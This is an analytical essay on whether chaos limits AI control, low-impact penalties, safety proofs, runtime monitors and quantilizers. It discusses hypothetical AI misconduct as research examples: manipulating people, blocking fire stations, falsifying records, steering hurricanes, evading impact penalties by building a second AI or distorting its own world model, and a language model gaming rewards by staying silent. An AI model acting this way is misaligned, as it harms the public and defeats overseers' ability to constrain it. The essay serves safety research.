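In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows unless the controller keeps gathering information. Touchette and Lloyd write that a controller without any information about the state "merely acts as a perturbation". In the population model, errors near the target grow 1.9-fold each year, which adds log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits of uncertainty, so the controller needs at least that much new information a year just to keep the population as close to its target as it already is. Errors in the atmosphere can grow in a great many directions, and each direction adds to the information required.

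Their limit covers only a single step and only the goal of reducing entropy, as Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an agent that pursues rewards over many steps in a world with n states and a choice of m actions in each. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about how that world works gains n × log₂ m bits of information about it by learning the agent's best policy. With 1,000 states and two actions, that is 1,000 bits, so an agent is very unlikely to find the best policy by luck.

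These results limit how finely a controller can choose between outcomes, but not how much the outcomes differ in value. The coin under the cup might determine which of two permanent states a society ends up in, and the controller would still need only one bit of information to choose between them.

The van's 60 departure times give another example. If a program with perfect foresight can bring about an outcome, at least one of the 60 times leads to it, and a random choice has at least a 1 in 60 chance of picking such a time. Foresight can therefore make an outcome at most 60 times as likely as a random choice would make it. But if the outcome is a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, raising its probability from one in a billion to 60 in a billion raises expected deaths from 8 to 480. For an AI that writes text, the limit is useless, because even a short message has an astronomical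 number of possible wordings.

A little information can also give a lot of control. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, but it may allow a thief to erase a file of a million bits. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's limit. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that the "without feedback" term is the most that blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, including one in which the thief's first guess is certain to be right. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a LessWrong post, notes that such leverage exists only where the world is already set up for it. Human society has many such arrangements, including passwords, signatures and close votes, and they are much more reliable than butterfly effects.

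### The AI Impacts argument

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what even an extremely intelligent system could do, because its forecasts would have to start from imperfect measurements. The paper comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

Their standard example is pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces.

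AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a story people sometimes tell about advanced AI. An AI with no access to the outside world says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because at some point the chain would depend on something chaotic. It adds that few people base their worries about AI on this story.

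The calculation for the van supports that judgement. A change in tone of voice might well affect who is born and who later governs, but the AI could not have chosen its words to produce those effects.

The argument is less convincing when AI Impacts extends it to manipulation, because manipulation rarely needs an exact prediction. AI Impacts estimates that chaos among neurons typically magnifies errors in less than a second, so even an excellent copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore might not be able to find the perfect message by testing thousands of them on a simulated person. But people already manipulate each other well without simulating anyone's brain, as another commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay points out. Many people respond to flattery, threats and money in fairly predictable ways, and AI Impacts accepts that some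 human behaviour is predictable.

### Making the world more predictable

An AI may not need to predict a chaotic system if it can change or avoid it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the case from chaos proves too much, since people can't predict chaotic systems either and still make plans that work. Anyone claiming that a much more intelligent planner would do no better would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that there is no way around the chaotic parts.

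The essay's example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which often swings chaotically. Rapid vibration can hold it upright without anyone measuring or predicting its motion, because the vibration makes the upright position stable. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the vibration removes entropy without feedback.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where their flippers can control it. A reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that how unpredictable the ball is with no one playing doesn't show how well someone could play.

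AI Impacts accepts much of this, saying that engineers can sometimes remove chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, and that planners of every kind tend to prefer less chaos because it makes their plans easier to carry out. It cites the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. An AI with ambitious goals might therefore try to make its surroundings simpler and more uniform, which could itself harm the people living there.

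Both sides can be right. Chaos prevents an AI from arranging a particular storm or election decades later by choosing one departure time, but the AI can still reach its goals through plans that don't depend on such forecasts, just as a firm that cannot forecast next month's rain can still buy waterproof vans.

The most promising ways for an AI to steer the future are what Friederich calls insensitive causes, which have the same effect under many conditions. A scheduling program with a harmful goal could send vans to block the exit of a fire station, falsify the firm's safety records, or pay someone to do something dangerous. These methods would work in most weather, regardless of what the cyclist was doing that morning. Their regularity also makes them easier to include in a world model than a butterfly effect, although a capable AI may have learned regularities that the model's builders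 missed.

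## Can an AI be forbidden to cause harm or large changes when every act has endless effects?

A rule that an AI must never cause harm would stop the scheduling program from blocking a fire station. Taken literally, it would also stop the program from sending the van out at all. Either departure time changes who is born, and some of the people born as a result will kill someone in a road accident. Moral rules against harming people have the same problem.

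### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that anyone who accepts the usual rules against doing harm should do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and present it as a reason to revise the rules.

MacAskill and Mogensen start from the claim that ordinary acts have huge effects that nobody can foresee. If people have one child each on average and live for 80 years, there is about one conception for every 29,000 days of human life. A driver who slightly alters the timing of 29,000 days in other people's lives will therefore change one conception on average. MacAskill and Mogensen put the figure at 700,000 days, but that appears to be the number of hours in a lifetime. They also cite estimates that an American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime and that three in every 1,000 accidents involve a death,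 which gives each new driver about a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident.

None of this requires the weather to change. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory "a red herring", because small causes can have large effects in systems that are not chaotic.

The argument then needs four moral claims:

- Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm to happen.
- Reasons against harming one person are stronger than reasons to give another an equal benefit. For example, a driver racing to save five people from the tide may not run over someone on the path.
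- Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing it. Someone with a single dose of medicine should let a colleague save five people with it instead of saving one person herself.
- Nobody has more reason to expect remote harms from acting than from doing nothing, or to expect more harms than benefits.

Suppose a death counts as −2 if you cause it and −1 if you only allow it, while a life saved counts as +1 either way. A remote event that is equally likely to kill or save someone then contributes

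if you act: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

if you do nothing: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

A thousand such events give acting a score of −500, far more than a delivered parcel could make up for. In Greaves's symmetry argument, remote effects cancel because a death and a life saved have equal weight. Here the effects don't cancel, and each further one lowers the score for acting.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday acts to shaking a sealed box that contains two enchanted dice. Shaking the box earns you $1. A low roll also saves a life, but a high roll kills someone. They think anyone who accepts the usual rules against causing harm should leave the box alone, and that driving to the supermarket is much the same.

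The argument also assumes that doing nothing counts as allowing harm rather than causing it. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this as the normal view but admit exceptions. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you lie still while they suffocate, you have done more than allow their death. An AI that runs a city's traffic lights may be in a similar position, because switching itself off could cause crashes.

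### Ways out and what they cost

Lenman would ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. This requires some probability below which a harm no longer counts. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that brings a small benefit but has a chance, just below that threshold, of killing one person. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, a fixed threshold implies that this makes no difference, which is hard to believe. A fixed threshold of one in a million would also let the parcel firm ignore a one-in-two-million chance of a death on every delivery, though ten million deliveries would kill about five people. The threshold therefore has to fall as the possible harm grows, and then very unlikely disasters count again.

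Another option is to forbid only harms that people intend or use as a means to their goals. Richard Yetter Chappell discusses this idea in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) and credits it to David O'Brien. The firm doesn't intend any future crash, so this rule lets the van leave. But the driver racing to the beach doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, so we would need another rule to forbid that death. For an AI system, the verifier would also have to establish what the system intends, which a model of traffic cannot show.

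A third reply appeals to what people could accept in advance. Leaving at 9:02 makes no identifiable person worse off in expectation and makes the customer slightly better off, so nobody has grounds to object beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose AI will prevent it from stopping for a pedestrian if running them over would save more patients. Suppose the ambulance would save 50 residents a year and kill 10, and everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian. It would improve everyone's chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

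This third reply is still the most convincing one for the van. The ambulance will foreseeably kill someone in front of it, whereas nobody can connect the 9:02 departure to any particular victim. A safety specification could limit how much an output raises each person's risk and separately forbid running people over. The drawback is that it would protect a victim on the road more than an equally real victim in the next century. Chappell suspects that many intuitions about harm depend on how noticeable the victim is, and noticeability would be a poor basis for the distinction.

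Some philosophers would also say that an act cannot harm people who would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act owed their existence to it. If the van's delay changes the weather at the rate found in the models, this would take only about a century. But the delay might still harm any of the roughly eight billion people alive today.

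MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, in which people devote their lives to improving the distant future. Their reasons for acting can then be as strong as the reasons against. This is extremely demanding for people and looks dangerous as a rule for AI, because an AI built to schedule parcel deliveries would have a strong justification for trying to reshape the future instead of doing its job, which it would have no justification for doing.

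### A penalty for large changes

Designers could instead discourage large changes of every kind, without first defining harm. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein propose an AI that maximises

U = u − μR

Here u measures the AI's success at its task, such as the number of parcels delivered on time, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Only u has an upper limit, so success at the task cannot make up for an enormous impact. The baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. The signal that turns on the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, which gives that world a definite probability.

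Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the AI making breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact, since any small thing could have changed the result. R should therefore include only predictable changes. But if the AI knows how the voter reacts to apricots, Alice's victory is predictable and R is large. The same breakfast can therefore count as low or high impact depending on what the AI knows.

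To calculate R, designers choose a huge number of varied quantities. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. Each combination of values is one coarse-grained state of the world, and R is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to any state's probability. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

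A small example uses only two quantities, the weather and share prices on one day next year. The numbers are invented.

| State | AI off | AI sends the van at 9:02 | AI rigs the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy, shares up | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stormy, shares down | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Calm, shares up | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Calm, shares down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

R is 0 for the van and 0.30 for the rigged market. If the histories with and without the delay have become independent by then, the chance that they are in different states is

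1 − (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 74%

The delay therefore probably changes what happens that day, but it adds nothing to the penalty.

The formula can miss a catastrophe when the designers track many quantities. Suppose they track whether humanity is alive, along with 30 other quantities that behave like fair coins, and the AI kills everyone without affecting those 30. Each state has a probability of at most about one in a billion, with or without the AI, so R is about one in a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein allow other ways of measuring the gap. Total variation distance would work better, because it also covers broader events such as "humanity is dead". It is 1 for the extinction, 0.5 for the rigged market and 0 for the van.

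### Importance and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much it matters to know that the AI is on. They would penalise the AI if this knowledge changed the expected value on any of a large collection of value scales, whatever other facts someone already knew.

Chaos makes those other facts a problem, because someone who already knew the exact state of the air might be able to tell from the van's departure time whether a storm will form. The list of facts has to leave out such fine detail, or every output will count as important.

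Another of their measures is based on detectability. An ideal reasoner receives randomly chosen data about the world, perhaps from 50 years later, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The more data the reasoner needs, the lower the impact. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace in any record.

This measure suits chaotic effects well. The van's influence on the air ends up scattered among fine details, so the reasoner would need nearly all of them to detect it. But ordinary records can make a trivial act look important. The proposed test is whether the data are, on average, more than ten times as probable under one answer as under the other. Suppose the firm's dispatch log is a billion times more probable with the AI on. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoner's sample includes the log brings the average ratio to about 1,000.

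All these penalties must also leave the AI able to do something useful. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no value of μ at which the AI is both useful and safe, partly because the mere news that the AI had acted might change the world.

One proposal for allowing useful acts with a large impact splits the work between two AIs. In its example, they aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and cares only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can treat its own impact as low, but together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

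### Keeping options open

Later proposals measure how an act changes what the AI could still do. *Low impact agency*, by Danilo Naiff and Shashwat Goel, reviews two of them. *Relative reachability* penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states of max(reachability under the baseline − reachability after the act, 0)

Reachability runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for states that take longer to reach. Suppose we ignore travel time and there are four states, in which a parcel is either in the van or delivered and the customer's bicycle is either intact or crushed. If the van crushes the bicycle, the two states with an intact bicycle become unreachable and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Delivering the parcel adds no penalty, because the driver could take it back.

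If a state includes the position of every molecule, the penalty no longer distinguishes between acts. After a 9:02 departure, the AI can reach practically none of the exact states it could have reached after leaving at 9:00, so the penalty for the delay is as large as for a catastrophe. Victoria Krakovna, who helped to develop relative reachability, discusses this in an online thread, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. She accepts that in a chaotic world every action is irreversible, as is inaction, but thinks an AI can still preserve options described in broad terms. For example, it can still reach some world in which the bicycle is whole, even though it cannot return to exactly the same world.

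*Attainable utility preservation* uses a list of extra goals that the AI is not actually pursuing. It penalises an act for changing how well the AI could achieve them:

penalty = total change in attainable value, up or down ÷ total attainable value after doing nothing

According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), counting gains as well as losses helps avoid giving the AI a reason to protect particular abilities. Counting both also discourages the AI from gaining power, as another invented example shows.

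| Extra goal | Value attainable after doing nothing | After sending the van at 9:02 | After seizing a rival's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the suburbs by noon | 8 | 7.9 | 16 |
| Keep vans fuelled | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Deliver emergency medicine | 2 | 2.1 | 22 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.01 | 1.9 |

Attainable value is an average over possible futures, so unpredictable weather has little effect on it if the weather is as likely to help as to hinder. The averaging helps only if the goals concern things like deliveries. Krakovna warns that randomly chosen goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, and these irrelevant details would dominate the penalty.

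*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the AI's own options but does not directly protect those of the people it affects. According to Naiff and Goel, an AI that may not increase its own power could get round the rule by building a second AI or persuading a person to act for it.

Both penalties also need a safe baseline, and doing nothing isn't always safe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car that would crash if it did nothing as it entered a bend.

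### Chaotic Hurricanes

Chaotic Hurricanes is a test case for penalties of this kind. An AI has to cool a data centre, and anything it does will disturb the air and change where hurricanes strike, although their total number stays about the same. If it cools the centre normally, the hurricanes it causes hit empty land of little value. It could also send hurricanes into industrial countries, which would cut their greenhouse gas emissions and make the centre easier to cool. A good penalty should allow normal cooling but prevent the attack.

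A penalty based on the number of hurricanes wouldn't penalise the attack, and one based on every change in a hurricane's path would forbid normal cooling too. Armstrong and Levinstein's R can distinguish the attack from normal cooling if the designers include the right quantity. Suppose the chance that a hurricane devastates a major industrial region this year is 5% whether the AI is off or cools the centre normally. If the AI can steer hurricanes reliably, the attack raises that chance to nearly 100%, so R is about 0.95 for the attack and zero for normal cooling.

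This result depends on using the AI's own forecast. If R is calculated with a weaker model that can't predict hurricanes, the estimated chance is 5% in all three cases and the attack incurs no penalty. Krakovna raises this problem in the thread. People usually hold one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict, but an AI that followed the same rule would have a reason to pursue its goals through butterfly effects. The easiest remedy she sees is to restrict the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

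Given the limits on steering through chaos, this is a realistic concern mainly for a system that acts repeatedly and measures the results.

### Whose predictions, and whose variables?

Using the AI's own forecast creates other difficulties. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI has an incentive to alter its model so that it "believes" its impact is low. Armstrong and Levinstein have a similar worry about an AI that can rewrite the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They suggest that an AI committed to low impact would want its later versions to share the commitment, but don't find this fully reassuring.

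Even an honest AI's penalties would change as it learned more. If its instruments became a hundred times more precise, the total variation distance calculated earlier for the van's effect on the wind would rise from 0.0004 to 0.04, even though the van's departure would affect the air in the same way as before. An AI with perfect knowledge would find that almost everything it did had the largest possible impact, and a fixed μ would eventually stop it from acting.

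The choice of variables matters just as much. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its work has shifted the Earth's mass slightly, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be a minor change compared with that shift in mass. To avoid this, a penalty has to reflect what people care about. In the thread, Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, suspects this would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values directly, and that the penalty would then be unnecessary.

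Naiff and Goel think it would be easier to teach an AI what counts as a large change. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Designers can also be cautious and count a change as large if it seems large to anyone. This argument is reasonable for visible events like invasions, but weaker for slow or technical changes, whose importance people may not recognise until later. Too much caution would also leave the AI unable to do much. Rohin Shah, quoted in the thread, doubts that any measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI useful.

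### Tests on recent AI agents

Researchers first developed side-effect penalties for agents that learn by trial and error, often in simple simulated worlds. For agents based on language models, they have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and checked every change the agent made against the list. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

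Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For example, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of them they changed something without asking.

A list of authorised changes avoids the problem of chaos, because the test doesn't depend on what happens after the email arrives. For the same reason, it doesn't measure harm. An AI may forward the wrong email without harming anyone, or ruin someone's career with an authorised one.

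Penalties can reduce side effects, but they can also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do one another favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. Penalising this damage cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways, though this works only for errors that appear soon enough to report.

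Overman and Bayati adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. Their system increases the penalty's weight after each violation and lowers it after safe actions. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, it kept the violation rate close to the chosen targets. They note that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also assumes that the baseline action is harmless.

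## What can a safety proof promise about the long run?

A penalty gives an AI system a reason to avoid side effects, whereas a proof should rule them out or at least limit their probability. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that such proofs are impossible because chaos prevents anyone from building an accurate enough world model. They offered three replies.

### Three replies to the objection from chaos

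One reply is that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This keeps the guarantee from overstating what is known, but may make it too weak to be useful. For the weather forty years from now, a model that represents its uncertainty accurately can give only the usual odds for the time of year. If fatal storms are common in the region, the model cannot support a guarantee that none will occur, regardless of when the van leaves. At most, it can support a claim that the odds are the same for both departure times.

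Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the AI systems people worry about most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, it should be predictable enough to model. This fits the limits on steering through chaos, since blocking a fire station is more likely to work and easier to model than arranging a storm. But a planner needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to consider every way of causing harm. A planner can also correct its mistakes as it goes, so it doesn't need to predict the whole course of events in advance.

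This reply also doesn't cover harm that nobody planned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Jessica Taylor's work at the institute, describes an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash. The AI has to predict some prices to make money, but it doesn't have to predict the crash, so its success wouldn't be evidence that anyone could have modelled the crash beforehand. Similarly, a scheduling program could be excellent at getting parcels delivered on time without modelling the schoolchildren its vans meet at 9:05.

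The remaining reply is that the objection applies to every method of making AI safe, since they all rely on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, because testing the program on last year's traffic assumes that next year's will be similar. But it doesn't show that proofs can provide the guarantees claimed for them, which are stronger than those claimed for most other methods.

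Some specifications hold whatever the world is like. For example, a program that can only choose times between 9:00 and 10:00 will never send a van out at 3:00. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore go too far when they add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. They themselves put specifications that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of world models. Chaos doesn't affect whether these specifications hold, but they cover little beyond the output itself.

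### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an unreliable model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that, according to the model, the AI meets its specification for n steps. In the real world, it will then do so with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Steps | Guarantee if ε = 0.001 | Guarantee if ε = 0.00001 |
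|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

The formula treats every model error as a violation, so the real system may be much safer than the guarantee suggests. It also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance at each step, it might be that no two errors ever occur in the same run. Their probabilities would then add up, and with ε = 0.001 the guarantee could fall to zero after 1,000 steps.

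The van's traffic model runs from 9:00 to midnight, which is 900 steps of one minute. The specification required the chance of injury to be below one in a million. To keep the total chance of a model error below that limit, ε would have to be about one in 900 million per step, or one error in 1,700 years of continuous running.

A model that tried to predict the exact position of every molecule would be wrong almost immediately. For a model that gives probabilities, ε can instead be the largest total variation distance between its probabilities for the next step and the true ones. Its probabilities for a whole history of n steps are then off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

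For some specifications, the errors don't keep adding up. In the two-state weather chain, half of any error in the odds disappears each day. If the model's daily odds are off by at most 0.001, its forecast for any single later day is off by at most

0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) = 0.002

A proof that the chance of a storm on any distant day is below 61% could therefore hold for ever, because the true chance is 60%, but a proof that some rare disaster will never happen gets weaker with each day it covers. This matters for one of the most ambitious applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate and proves that they work. Tipping points are a bigger obstacle there than chaotic weather, because the specification concerns long-run conditions and the climate might not recover from an error that pushed it past a tipping point.

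### Worst-case models

When nobody can put a probability on what will happen, Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to give a set of possibilities, much like a set of imprecise credences, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. They suggest this for human behaviour, because it might be impossible to build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret. The set should be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes some things that couldn't.

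Under chaos, the set of possible states grows very quickly. Suppose we know a quantity to within a millionth of its full range, and the error doubles at each step. After 10 steps, the error is about 0.1% of the range, and after 20 it covers all of it, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. By comparison, if the model had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee would still hold with 99.998% probability after 20 steps. Once the set covers the full range, the verifier can prove only what is true of every possible state.

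Feedback can stop this growth. Suppose a controller removes three-quarters of the doubled error at each step, but its measurements add a new error of one millimetre. Each step then leaves half the previous error, and the total never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 millimetres.

Some worst-case proofs hold forever without any forecast. Suppose the van travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before it starts braking and 10 while braking, so its stopping distance is 15 metres. If its controller never lets the gap to the vehicle in front fall below the stopping distance, the van will never run into that vehicle, even if the vehicle stops dead. The proof depends on the brakes working and nobody pulling into the gap, but not on predicting what the driver in front will do. Ammann lists several mathematical tools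 for such proofs, including barrier functions, which show that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it.

Proofs like this are much harder to find for an AI that talks to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, recommends it for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every reaction people could actually have. If the model allowed every conceivable reaction, no text could be proved safe, because the model would allow for any text leading some reader to commit murder. But a model that excluded some reactions might leave out ones that people do have.

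Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible or that anyone will verify non-trivial safety properties. The stopping-distance proof suggests that this is too pessimistic about some physical systems, but defenders of the framework have no similar proof about persuasion.

### Time limits and monitors

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. In the worst-case example, a fresh measurement every ten steps would keep the error to about 0.1% of the range. But a time limit doesn't make the model itself more accurate. With ε = 0.001, multiplying a hundred 100-step guarantees gives the same 0.005% as one 10,000-step guarantee.

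They also propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. The backup matters because turning off a self-driving car's controller in traffic could cause a crash. If the monitor caught 99% of model errors in time and the backup always worked, the effective ε would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001. The guarantee for 10,000 steps would then rise from 0.005% to 90%.

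The guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks that model, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee. The commenter who dismissed over-approximations overlooks this in calling monitoring an excellent idea that a real guarantee would make pointless. A better objection is that a monitor can catch only errors that show up soon enough, and a mistake about storms forty years from now will not.

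A specification with a time limit also doesn't cover harm that comes later, such as a parcel set to explode just after midnight. It could include conditions that must hold at midnight, for example that the van is parked and no dangerous parcel is left anywhere. That would cover dangers people can recognise in advance, but not a disturbance in the air that might lead to a storm.

Limiting the scale of harm also limits how much a small chance that the model is wrong can add to the expected harm.

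### A bound that needs no model of the weather

Taylor's *quantilizer* avoids the need to model remote effects by staying close to a baseline that people already trust. It ranks possible outputs by how useful they seem, then chooses at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. Suppose the baseline is how a human dispatcher would choose departure times, and q is 0.1. The quantilizer discards the 90% of the dispatcher's choices that seem least useful and makes each of the others ten times as likely. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, so for any cost that is never negative,

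expected cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the baseline

The harm can include a storm in forty years, even if nobody can model how a departure time might lead to one. As long as the world responds to a departure time the same way whoever chose it, the probability of any later event can rise at most tenfold. Chaos does not weaken this limit over time, because the limit applies to the choice of output and not to what follows.

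If the dispatcher's choice carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the quantilizer's choice carries a risk of at most one in 100,000. Total variation distance would give a much weaker bound, because the distance between the dispatcher's choices and the quantilizer's can be as large as 0.9, which by itself would allow the risk to rise to about 90%.

Repeated choices are a serious weakness. Suppose the dispatcher types six random digits into a lock that would release something dangerous, so the chance of entering the right code is one in a million. A quantilizer that ranked the correct digit first each time would enter the right code with certainty. Each choice makes the correct digit only ten times as likely, but six tenfold increases multiply to a million:

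one choice: 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵

six choices in sequence: 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The problem is smaller if each output has a separate risk of one in a million, because the total risk from six outputs is then at most 6 × 10⁻⁵. A quantilizer could also choose all six digits at once from the top tenth of the dispatcher's complete sequences. This would keep the limit on the total risk at 10⁻⁵ but leave less room to improve on the dispatcher.

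The bound is also useless for common harms. If the region has a 50% chance of a fatal storm in the next ten years whatever the van does, a tenfold limit doesn't rule out any increase, because ten times 50% is more than 100%. The actual change is probably close to zero, but the bound can't show that.

Counting only the difference from the baseline would not solve this, because some harms would then be negative and the guarantee would fail. Suppose the dispatcher is equally likely to choose 9:00, which happens to save a million future lives, or 9:02, which happens to lose a million. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that slightly prefers 9:02 for punctuality would always choose it and lose a million lives.

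Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves a general version of this. If hidden effects can be much worse than expected but not much better, quantilizing gives the best possible guarantee. If they can be unboundedly good or bad, only exact imitation of the baseline keeps any guarantee. Butterfly effects are of the second kind. However, the proof considers the worst case, in which the AI's preferences line up with the harmful effects. Nobody has a reason to expect them to line up in the case of a van's departure time, but that conclusion relies on the symmetry argument, not on the quantilizer's guarantee.

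Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In all three, they did better than an AI that maximised the stated reward, but they did clearly better than imitating human players in only one.

### When the baseline is an imitation

No dispatcher can state the probability of every possible output, so a practical quantilizer would probably use a model trained on human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple version that samples several outputs from a language model and keeps the best. Taking ten samples makes any output at most ten times as likely. But a model trained on human text might imitate a dishonest person, or an AI that is only pretending to be helpful. Taking more samples makes both better outputs and these rare, dangerous ones more likely.

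A deeper problem is that a careful imitator can't rule out much about how people would behave in a situation it has never seen them in (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*). Suppose a real dispatcher would have a one-in-a-billion chance of blocking a fire station during an unprecedented flood. An imitator with no records of floods might put the chance at one in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then raise it to one in a hundred, ten million times the dispatcher's real rate.

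Their paper concerns a related limit that developers have often used when training language models to earn rewards. It restricts the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the base model it started from:

KL = average of ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the base model)

The average is over what the trained model does. If the limit for a whole conversation is 10, the trained model can switch completely to any behaviour that the base model would show at least once in about 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). The switch counts against the limit mostly at the start. Once the behaviour is under way, the base model is also likely to continue it, so continuing adds almost nothing to the total.

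Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with an idealised imitator after any event that has never occurred before. A policy can then earn almost the largest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays limited, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. The divergence depends mainly on how simple the goal and the event are to describe. More training data barely helps, because there will always be simple events that haven't happened yet.

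They looked for this behaviour in Mixtral, a language model that played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply earned half the maximum. With a KL limit of 20, the model learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. A second AI judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a small KL divergence is enough for a model to switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It is not a full test of the theorem, which concerns far more capable systems.

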